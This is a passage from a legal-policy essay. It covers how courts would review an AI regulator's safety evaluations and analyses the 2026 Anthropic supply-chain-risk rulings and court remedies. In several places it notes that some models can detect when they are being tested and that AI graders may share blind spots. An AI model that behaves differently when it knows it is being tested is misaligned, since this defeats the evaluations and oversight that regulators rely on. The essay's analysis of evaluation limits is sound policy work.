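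Safety cases depend heavily on expert judgement, including where to set danger thresholds. Courts generally let an agency choose between qualified experts who disagree. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and critics in other industries say they create false confidence. Even so, a safety case may suit a generalist judge better than a set of scores, because it states its claims and assumptions in order and the judge can see which steps rest on measurement and which on opinion.

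The hardest evidence to assess concerns disasters that have never happened. The same sample safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if a model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. No test can measure a probability that small, and a few months without a disaster after release provide almost no evidence about it. A regulator would have to estimate it from assumptions about attackers, laboratories and safeguards. *Ethyl* and *Baltimore Gas* would both allow the regulator to act on that kind of reasoning, but it would be safer in court if it described the estimate as a judgement rather than a finding.

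### Whether the regulator has earned deference

The usual reason for courts to defer to an agency on science is that the agency knows more than the judge. A new AI regulator may not have that advantage, at least at first. The National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025) reports on a workshop held that April, as the Trump administration was cutting federal staff. William Schultz, a lawyer who helped plan the workshop, expected courts to keep deferring to the science in agency decisions. Andrew Rosenberg, a former fisheries official, wondered how judges would decide cases once the agencies had lost their experts.

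Courts also defer because Congress gave the decision to the agency, and that reason doesn't depend on how many scientists the agency employs. A court would not take over licensing decisions from an AI regulator just because the regulator had a staff of twelve, and judges rarely ask about staffing.

A shortage of experts would show in the administrative record, though. For example, the regulator might have copied the developer's conclusions without running or checking a single test, or left a serious technical objection unanswered. O'Connor deferred to a commission that had spent years on the question and could cite its own staff's studies. A regulator without comparable work could hardly claim "special expertise" just because the subject was difficult.

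The lack of settled methods is harder to deal with. If nobody knows how to measure a model's dangers reliably, it seems sensible for judges to let the regulator, which Congress made responsible, choose between imperfect methods. But the regulator still has to say how imperfect its method is. Both *Baltimore Gas* and *International Harvester* involved an agency making uncertain predictions, and the agency won only in *Baltimore Gas*, where it had set out its doubts.

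Some questions that look scientific are also policy questions. Howard Shelanski, a former White House regulatory official, gave the example at the workshop of dust that damages the lungs. How illness rises with exposure is a scientific question, but how much exposure counts as "dangerous" is a policy choice. In Anthropic's trial, the 63% was a measurement, while the 2.8 threshold was partly a decision about how much risk to accept. A regulator that adopted such a threshold would deserve deference because Congress had let it choose, but it would have to give its reasons. George Gray, a former EPA science adviser, said at the same workshop that the real fights are over numbers like these and that there is no agreed definition of an acceptable risk.

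### When the regulator uses AI to assess the model

A short-staffed regulator would be tempted to have one AI model grade another, because an evaluation can produce many thousands of transcripts, far more than a small office could read. Federal agencies already reported about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory.

Existing law covers part of this. Under older cases about mathematical models, an agency that relies on a model must explain the model's assumptions and defend any part that a challenger attacks. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using AI must likewise explain how it chose and prompted the system, how it checked the output and why it trusts the result. In their view, an official who simply approves the output has not made a reasoned decision. They quote the D.C. Circuit's rule that responsibility stays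 "with the agency rather than the computer". They mainly criticize a 2025 government proposal that allowed a person 12 minutes to review each deregulation plan written by AI.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* argues that the usual checks may not be enough. An AI system's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so the agency can't be sure that the system ignored forbidden factors. Officials can also hide their real reasons, but they swear an oath, and whistleblower and transparency laws help expose those reasons. The essay cites an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

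The objection is strongest when the AI system makes the decision, and weaker when it only sorts transcripts. If a system marks each answer as dangerous or harmless, staff can regrade a random sample by hand and publish how often they disagreed with the system. A court can understand that check without knowing how the system works.

The best available grader for a frontier model may come from the developer under review or from that developer's main rival. A grader trained on similar data could miss the same dangers as the model it assesses. A supplier may also refuse to disclose how its grader works, which would leave the regulator unable to answer a challenge. A regulator would be in a much better position if it used two graders from different suppliers and had people examine the cases where the graders disagreed.

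### Deferring to audits

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit": when an agency uses AI, courts would defer to audits of its systems rather than to its claimed expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, data, error rates, adversarial testing and later changes. It would also obtain independent confirmation that the system met set standards. If it did both, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

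Caputo is writing about the government's own AI tools, so his rule would cover the system that graded the transcripts but would not establish that the licensed model was safe. An extended rule could have courts presume that a licence was sound if independent auditors had checked the developer's safety case. That would be a much bigger step, because the presumption would then cover the main question before the court.

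The proposal's advantages are that it tells agencies in advance what they must do and lets an audit of one system support many decisions. Like Bazelon's position, it would have judges check the process and leave the technical substance to specialists. Under *Vermont Yankee*, judges therefore couldn't require the dossier on their own authority, although they could treat an untested grading system as weak evidence. Congress would have to make the audits compulsory.

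Caputo acknowledges several weaknesses. Judges can confirm that an audit took place, but not that it was accurate or covered the right questions. Officials may approve whatever the system recommends, and suppliers may resist inspection. An agency could also hide a political choice, such as how many dangerous answers to tolerate, inside a technical setting. He says that if auditing becomes more expensive as fast as AI becomes more complex, the dossier will only add paperwork.

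A more basic problem is that audits need standards, and frontier AI doesn't yet have settled ones. Financial auditors can apply widely recognised accounting rules. An auditor of an AI evaluation would have to decide how much testing is enough and how to treat a model that can detect it is being tested, the same questions the regulator was struggling with. If the two sides then hired experts who disagreed about the audit, the judge, like Leventhal, would have to read the technical evidence to see whether the reasoning was sound. For now, a court could reasonably give an audit weight as evidence, but a legal presumption should wait until auditors agree on what a good evaluation looks like.

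## National security decisions: the two Anthropic rulings

In 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) for shutting it out of the military's supply chain. The litigation raised questions of authority, procedure and reasons, and is the fullest test so far of how American courts review government action over a developer's safety restrictions. On 27 August a trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a parallel challenge by two votes to one.

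The government excluded Anthropic after the company refused to allow two military uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic itself thought Claude wasn't ready for those uses, and neither court had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### From a contract dispute to two lawsuits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The agreement banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see how the defence department used the model.

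That autumn, officials asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

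The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. Just over an hour later, in a post on X, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with the company, and called the decision "final."

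On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes that let officials exclude risky suppliers of information technology. An early critique in Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before then, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
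| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |
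| Notice to the supplier | Not required; the Secretary must consult officials and notify Congress | Required before the decision, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where to sue | A federal trial court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Because of the last row, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling

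Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation in March and ruled them unlawful in August. The government's whole rationale for the designation came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin tested that rationale against the statute.

Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that section 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". When Congress passed the section, a Senate committee was worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The government replied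 that Anthropic's public hostility, and an employee's question about the use of Claude in one operation, showed that the company might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support that inference, even with the greatest possible deference to the government.

The evidence also didn't support the government's technical claim. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company can't access a model once the military has deployed it, that deployed models don't change by themselves, and that the department tests and approves every replacement. The government produced no contrary evidence. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

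This part of the ruling reflects what the government failed to file, so it doesn't establish that testing would catch a sabotaged model. Since some models can detect when they are being tested, a better-prepared department could have argued that approval testing offers limited protection. It would still have had to explain why that justified excluding Anthropic but not its competitors.

Lin also found two procedural breaches. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth merely repeated the statutory phrase that no such measures were available, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government said that this wouldn't address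 Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael hadn't raised the point in his memo, and that ordinary contracting rules already restrict many subcontracts with excluded companies.

The second breach was that the wrong official wrote the memo. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but nobody had amended the regulation, so it still bound the department under the *Accardi* rule. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind or prompted Congress to act.

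She then examined the stated reasons. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth didn't sign the determination until Tuesday. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official may start with a preferred result, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

The government's justification also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that live access to the model was "not DoW's true concern".

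Lin concluded that the security rationale looked like a pretext, and she applied the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation. She pointed to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She also cited Michael's 4 March email to Amodei, sent the day after the determination, about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing government uses of Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

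The email is more ambiguous than Lin acknowledged. If the danger lay in Anthropic's contract terms, a deal that removed those terms might have removed the danger too. But the government's lawyers had undermined that explanation by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract.

Lin's constitutional rulings applied to the President's order as well as Hegseth's actions. Under the Fifth Amendment, a company can claim due process if the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. The government had labeled Anthropic a security risk and ended its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic knew that officials disliked its terms, but learned the factual case against it only after suing. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of the technology. She saw no emergency that justified acting before giving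 notice, because the department controlled when it would install any new version of Claude. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed the entire administrative record publicly.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions and that such actions would deter an ordinary speaker. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. It argued that the dispute was about a contract and that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin rejected this because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years, during which it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's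 "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased.

Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin thought this more lenient test didn't apply because Hegseth's order covered private deals with no connection to the military. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the test had applied.

The judge rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She cancelled the designation and agreed to a permanent injunction, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

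### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Department of War reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court decided both petitions together.

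In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 Act covers. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

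The majority therefore considered a different danger from the one Lin had rejected. She had looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude. Katsas thought it enough that restrictions Anthropic openly built into the model might keep it from doing what the military wanted. He described how the company trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of values, including privacy and political freedom.

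This reading could also apply to other leading developers, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. One of Katsas's examples is Claude's refusal to help make biological or nuclear weapons. If training a refusal counts as manipulating a product to deny a function, almost any built-in safeguard could satisfy the definition. An official would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that milder measures weren't reasonably available.

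Section 4713 also requires a written finding on milder measures, and the majority upheld Hegseth's. Clearinghouse quotes its conclusion that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution. The rule about which official must assess the risk didn't help Anthropic in the Washington case, because it comes from the regulations under section 3252, not section 4713.

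Anthropic again argued that the department's reasons were pretextual, but the majority held that the exclusion wasn't arbitrary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority took the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, so the two courts may have read much the same explanation. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing the June decision, which the department made after Anthropic had seen the case against it. That decision was less vulnerable to the objection that officials had written up their reasons over a weekend.

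The majority thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to object. It rejected the free speech claim because it held that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for stricter AI regulation. Lin had instead been concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. A court could accept that officials didn't care about Amodei's views on regulation and still conclude that they punished him for airing the dispute.

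Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

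The two rulings are compatible. Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain under section 4713. Lin's ruling stops federal agencies from carrying out the President's ban and the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban on private dealings with the company.

### How much the statutes explain

The definitions account for part of the split. In 2010 Congress wrote about an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, but in 2018 it wrote about "any person" who might "manipulate" one. A domestic supplier with honest motives fits the later wording more easily. The change of verb probably matters more than the change of subject, because Lin objected to the kind of conduct as well as to who was responsible. Subversion implies hostility, whereas a developer that trains a model to refuse orders could be said to manipulate it openly.

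The new words can still be read narrowly. "Manipulate" ends a list that also includes sabotage, malicious additions and theft of data. Judges often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, which here would mean only hostile or underhand interference. The majority read the term more broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different set of threats. His objection has some force, although a statute's history can't override clear text, and Congress did choose broader language the second time.

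Late notice might comply with section 4713, which lets an official delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The official must then let the supplier respond as soon as practicable. It is less clear that there was an emergency in March, because the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and continued to use it in the meantime. The department could plausibly say that it needed the time because the military already depended on the model, and that it urgently needed to prevent new dependence. But Anthropic could have answered a letter within days, and a short delay would have added little risk to a six-month transition.

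The cases also covered different actions. Lin was reviewing the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, which his lawyers admitted no statute authorised. Because these measures were so much broader than the supposed danger, punishment was a natural explanation for them. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is much easier to justify as a purchasing decision.

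These differences can't fully explain why the two rulings diverge. Both statutes require the same finding about less intrusive measures. As Lin emphasised, the constitutional right to notice applies however Congress worded the urgency provision. The two courts also described some of the same events very differently.

| Event | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refused some government requests | The main example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem | Restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked |
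| Someone at Anthropic questioned its use in a military operation | The company took no action, and Amodei confirmed that it had no objection | The department couldn't be sure that Claude would perform as needed |
| Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term | A contracting position, which says nothing about sabotage | A genuine reason to exclude the company |

The two columns may both be accurate. Lin asked what the events showed about Anthropic's intentions, and the majority asked what they meant for someone relying on Claude in a war. The judges focused on those questions partly because of the definitions and partly because of their views on how far a court should trust the Defense Secretary.

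### Deference on national security

Courts have long deferred to the executive on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that an employment board couldn't review the merits of the refusal, because predicting who might endanger secrets is a judgement for the agency. It added that Congress could provide otherwise. Congress did provide for judicial review in section 4713, on grounds that closely follow section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4713 therefore gives little support to the idea that judges should apply only minimal scrutiny.

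Lin relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training, even for peaceful purposes. The justices deferred to officials' view that such help frees resources for violence. But they also warned, in a passage Lin quoted, that national security doesn't justify "abdication of the judicial role". She accepted that she owed the government deference, but found that it had made no reasoned judgement about sabotage to which she could defer.

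The other two judges seemed more concerned about the consequences of being wrong in wartime. At the argument, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That uncertainty is a reason for caution about any frontier model, so it doesn't by itself justify excluding one supplier while buying from its rivals. The stronger reason is that Anthropic, unlike those rivals, had refused the department's terms.

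Earlier cases mostly favour Anthropic on procedure. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), the State Department had designated an Iranian opposition group with a presence in the United States as a terrorist organisation. The D.C. Circuit held that officials normally had to show the group the unclassified evidence and let it reply before they acted, but the judges wouldn't examine whether the group really threatened national security. In 2010 the same court found a similar breach because the State Department hadn't shown the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (*PMOI*) the unclassified evidence before refusing to lift its designation.

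The D.C. Circuit applied this rule again in *Hesai* on 18 August 2026. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies, which made it ineligible for some contracts. The court held that officials should have warned the company first, because they had shown no particular need for urgency. It also refused to presume that a reply would have made no difference. In her decision nine days later, Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic worse than Hesai.

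Five weeks later the same court let the department notify Anthropic afterwards. The two cases may be distinguishable because the 2018 Act expressly allows delay, the country was in an armed conflict, and Anthropic had already spent months arguing with officials about its terms. But negotiating over contract language doesn't notify a company that officials think it might sabotage a weapon system, and early notice can correct errors like the technical mistake in Michael's memo. On this point Lin's ruling is easier to reconcile with *Hesai*.

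These cases are less useful on substance, because the courts in *NCRI*, *PMOI* and *Hesai* found only procedural errors and left the designations in force. *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021) is a closer precedent for Lin's review of the evidence. In that case, a trial judge in Washington temporarily blocked the Chinese phone maker's listing as a military company. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award to its founder. The judge doubted that such thin evidence showed any threat.

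*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the government's best precedent on predicting risk. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. TikTok argued that the government had no proof that China had used the app to collect Americans' data for spying. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, accepting that officials may act on a reasonable prediction of harm. The Defense Department can likewise argue that it need not wait for Claude to fail in battle before acting.

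The TikTok case is only partly comparable. Congress made the judgement about TikTok itself, after hearings and years of official concern about a company subject to Chinese law. In Anthropic's case, a Secretary made the judgement over a few days, about an American company that his own department had cleared to handle top-secret work. The Court also found that the aim of protecting data justified the TikTok law, whatever Congress thought of the content on the app. It didn't have to consider officials denouncing the target's ideology while announcing a penalty, as happened in Anthropic's case.

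### The arguments over the two rulings

Supporters of the department think judges shouldn't make it depend on a supplier that has a say over military operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the D.C. Circuit's ruling on that ground. The America First Policy Institute argued in its brief for the government that a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. In the institute's view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the American public.

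This is a good argument for buying from another vendor. Lin accepted it to that extent, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from. The harder question is whether an official may also apply a statutory label associated with saboteurs and keep the company's product out of other contractors' work. The department's best argument is that cancelling its own contracts would have left Claude inside systems that other companies supply. If officials had said this in March and explained why ordinary subcontracting rules were inadequate, Lin would have had a much harder case to decide.

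Contractors worry about the precedent. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves companies less certain of where they stand. An AI developer might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to write down firm limits on military use, or at least not to defend them in public. That would be a perverse result for safety policy, since published limits are among the few things outsiders can hold a developer to.

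Lin's critics can point to a different risk, that a judge who reads hostile posts as proof of motive might block a sound security decision because of how an official announced it. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had recently upheld an executive order on national security grounds despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language here appeared in the orders themselves, and because the government had shown no legitimate security reason for such broad bans. The distinction is sound for the two posts but less obviously so for the section 3252 designation, a formal document that covered only procurement for national security systems, although Michael's complaints about the press helped Anthropic there too.

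### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier precedent.

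The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major disputes since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those three cases don't show how often the court refuses requests for full-court review, and appeals courts grant very few of them. Still, Henderson's dissent and the tension with *Hesai* make this petition stronger than most.

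The government appealed against Lin's temporary injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No separate appeal against her August decision appears to have been reported. If the Ninth Circuit reviews that decision, it will interpret section 3252, so it could affirm Lin without rejecting the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act. The two appeals courts would find it harder to avoid disagreeing about due process and free speech, and such a disagreement would give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

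## Remedies, delay and what happens after a regulator loses

Judge Lin cancelled Anthropic's supply chain designation and forbade agencies to carry out the President's ban. That is more than most companies get when they beat a regulator in court. More often, the same officials decide again, and they may reach the same result with better reasons.

### Cancelling a decision or leaving it in force

Section 706 requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Some scholars think this means they must vacate it every time, but most courts believe they have a choice. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) quotes the usual test, which comes from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993). In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had exempted universities from its annual fees, partly because they couldn't pass the cost on to customers. It hadn't properly explained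 why uranium processors with a similar complaint still had to pay.

The D.C. Circuit sent the fee rule back to the commission without cancelling it. The court considered how serious the rule's flaws were, including how much doubt there was that the commission had chosen correctly, and the disruption from "an interim change that may itself be changed". The commission seemed able to fix its explanation, and cancelling the rule would have required it to refund money that it could never collect again.

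Sometimes even the challengers want the decision left in force. After the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the EPA had to consider the cost of regulating power plants, most of the electricity companies that had sued asked the D.C. Circuit not to cancel the rule. They had already invested in pollution controls and were recovering the cost. The court agreed, and the EPA reissued the rule within months, using evidence it already had.

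In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government asked for remand without vacatur, which would have sent the designation back to the department but left it in force. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused. The Ninth Circuit had once left a flawed air pollution decision in force because cancelling it might have caused blackouts, but the government showed no comparable harm from cancelling Anthropic's designation, even though Lin's temporary order had already suspended it for five months. She also distinguished *NCRI*, *PMOI* and *Hesai*, where the only errors were procedural. Anthropic's designation exceeded the statute, and the department couldn't fix that by following the right steps.

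### Why the order matters more for AI

Suppose a statute forbids releasing a frontier model without a licence. The same court order would have very different effects depending on whether the regulator had granted or refused the licence.

| Court's order | If the regulator granted the licence | If the regulator refused the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Remand without vacatur | The developer can keep offering the model | The refusal stands |
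| Remand with vacatur | The developer must stop, but downloaded copies survive | The application is pending again, and the developer still can't release |
| Stay during the case | The release waits | Usually nothing changes, because suspending a refusal doesn't create a licence |
| Injunction | The court can forbid the release | The court can set a deadline for a new decision, but will rarely order a licence |

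A court will dictate the result of a remand only in what Glicksman and Hammond call "rare circumstances", such as when an agency has already delayed and further delay threatens irreparable harm. If a statute requires approval before release, a developer that successfully challenges a refusal therefore has to wait for the judgment and then for the regulator's new decision. Developers would fare much better under a statute that let them release models unless the regulator ordered them to stop, because they could release a model as soon as a court cancelled the order. Congress would largely settle who bears the burden of delay by choosing between these two designs.

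A wrongly granted licence is harder to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, although people may already have used it to write attack software. If the developer has published the weights, a court can stop it from distributing more copies but can't retrieve the ones people already have. *Allied-Signal* doesn't fit this problem well, because its second factor concerns the disruption from cancelling a decision. A safety group would have to argue that the danger of leaving the model available makes the regulator's error more serious.

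The form of the order also affects other companies. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably can't issue injunctions that protect people who haven't sued, but it left open whether they can cancel an agency's rule for everyone. If they can, one developer's successful challenge to a testing standard would free its competitors from the standard too.

### Stays while the case runs

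Because final remedies may come too late, the most important ruling in an AI case could be the first one, on whether to suspend the regulator's decision until the court has reviewed it. The test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man from Cameroon wanted to remain in the United States while a court considered his deportation. The court weighs four factors:

- whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
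- whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay would substantially injure others;
- where the public interest lies.

When the government is the opposing party, the last two factors in the test for a stay, harm to the other side and the public interest, merge. The D.C. Circuit applied the test to Anthropic in April 2026. It accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it had no way to recover lost revenue if it won. But the judges thought the harm was mostly financial and of uncertain size. They cited Amodei's own statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and press reports that the dispute had been good for Anthropic's business. They gave more weight to the burden on the military and refused the stay without deciding who was likely to win. They did call the legal questions "novel and difficult", and they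 put the case on a fast schedule.

The refusal put Anthropic at a practical disadvantage. According to Bot Mutiny, the department had ordered on 6 March that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September, 23 days before the court ruled. If Anthropic had won, it would have been asking to return to systems from which the department was already supposed to have removed its products.

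In California, by contrast, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. That early order also strengthened Anthropic's case for a final remedy, since the government had complied with it for months and could not point to any resulting damage. Interim relief produces such evidence only when it allows the disputed activity to go ahead. A stay that keeps a model off the market prevents any harm from its release, but it reveals little about whether the release would have been harmful.

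A safety group seeking such a stay would also face a test that works badly for a small chance of an enormous loss. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The group could easily show that publishing model weights is irreversible. But if its own experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, the harm would not be likely in any ordinary sense.

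Congress could tell courts to weigh the size of a possible disaster as well as its probability. It could also make any licence to publish weights take effect only after 30 days, so that a judge had time to consider a stay. The developer would have to wait a month, which is a short delay given that publication can't be reversed.

### Injunctions

To get a permanent injunction, the plaintiff must show that its injury is irreparable, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

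Courts are not supposed to add an injunction when cancelling the unlawful decision, known as vacatur, is enough. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Agriculture Department had approved alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller without first completing a full environmental study. A trial judge cancelled the approval, then also banned almost all planting and any partial approval until the study was finished. The Supreme Court struck down both bans. The department might have allowed limited planting with safeguards to stop the altered gene from spreading, and anyone who objected could have challenged that decision separately. By the same reasoning, a judge who cancelled a model's licence shouldn't also stop the regulator from approving a restricted release to vetted users.

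Lin found that vacatur wasn't enough for Anthropic, because cancelling Hegseth's decisions wouldn't stop agencies from carrying out the President's separate order. Anthropic also had strong evidence of harm. Its undisputed estimate was that the measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause before the injunction took effect.

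### Court time and release cycles

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026, so they offer a direct measure of how long a developer might wait.

| Step | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on interim relief | Day 17, granted | Day 30, refused |
| Ruling on the merits | Day 171, mostly for Anthropic | Day 200, against Anthropic |

Neither case was slow. The D.C. Circuit expedited its case, and Lin decided hers without a trial. When Morse wrote about Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 20 November, the D.C. Circuit case had lasted 256 days and was still open.

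Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, 73 days later. A developer that kept up that pace would release two more models before either court ruled. Even the 130 days between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 were shorter than both cases. A developer refused a licence would often do better to add safeguards and apply again than to sue. It would have more reason to sue if the regulator meant to apply the same disputed test to its next model, because the ruling would still matter after the first model was obsolete.

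### What challengers get after a remand

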